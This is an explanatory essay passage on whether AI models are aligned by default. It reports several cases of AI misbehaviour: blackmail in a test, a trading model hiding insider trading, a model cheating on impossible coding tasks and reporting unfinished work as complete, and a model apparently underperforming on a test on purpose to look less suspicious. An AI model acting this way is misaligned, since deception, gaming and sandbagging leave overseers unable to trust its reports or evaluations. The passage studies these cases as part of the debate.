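The evidence for alignment by default also shows that models learn more than good norms. Anthropic found a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents desperation and seems to come largely from pre-training. Strengthening it made the model more likely to commit blackmail in a test. Training easily selects a broad concept, but this helps only if the concept is the right one. Emergent misalignment shows that training can select the wrong one, since fine-tuning on bad medical advice led a model to endorse harm on other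 subjects.

Other optimists argue from how models behave. In 2025, some pointed out that chat models were mostly kind and truthful, and that better models generally followed instructions better, despite much more training by reward. When models did cheat on a task, they often admitted it if asked. The optimists also discounted well-known cases of deception. In one test by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader used inside information and hid it, but its managers had pressed it hard to make money, and the behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it. If models respond this well to being told what people want, each generation could help align the next.

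Critics replied that models also invent quotations and report unfinished work as complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when the prompt asked it to say if a task could not be done. Some optimists saw such failures as mistakes that better models would stop making. The Cosmos Institute compares the failures to the behaviour of overworked employees and recommends similar remedies, such as clearer instructions and rewards for admitting partial failure. But a familiar human failing can still be dangerous in a system more capable than the people supervising it, and people with ordinary human values sometimes seize power.

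The two sides also disagree about whether current behaviour predicts how more capable models will behave. Critics compare today's models to a weak chess program, which doesn't aim for favourable endgames until it can recognise them. A model likewise may not seek power until it is capable enough for power to help with its tasks. Optimists answered that models could already explain why an AI might want power, yet showed no sign of planning to take it. By 2026 there was some evidence of strategic concealment, since Mythos seems to have deliberately underperformed on at least one test to look less suspicious. The Cosmos Institute points out that people under evaluation also manage their reputations, and that the test itself may have prompted the behaviour. Either way, good behaviour under evaluation is weaker evidence about a model's motives if the model can tell what its evaluators are looking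 for.
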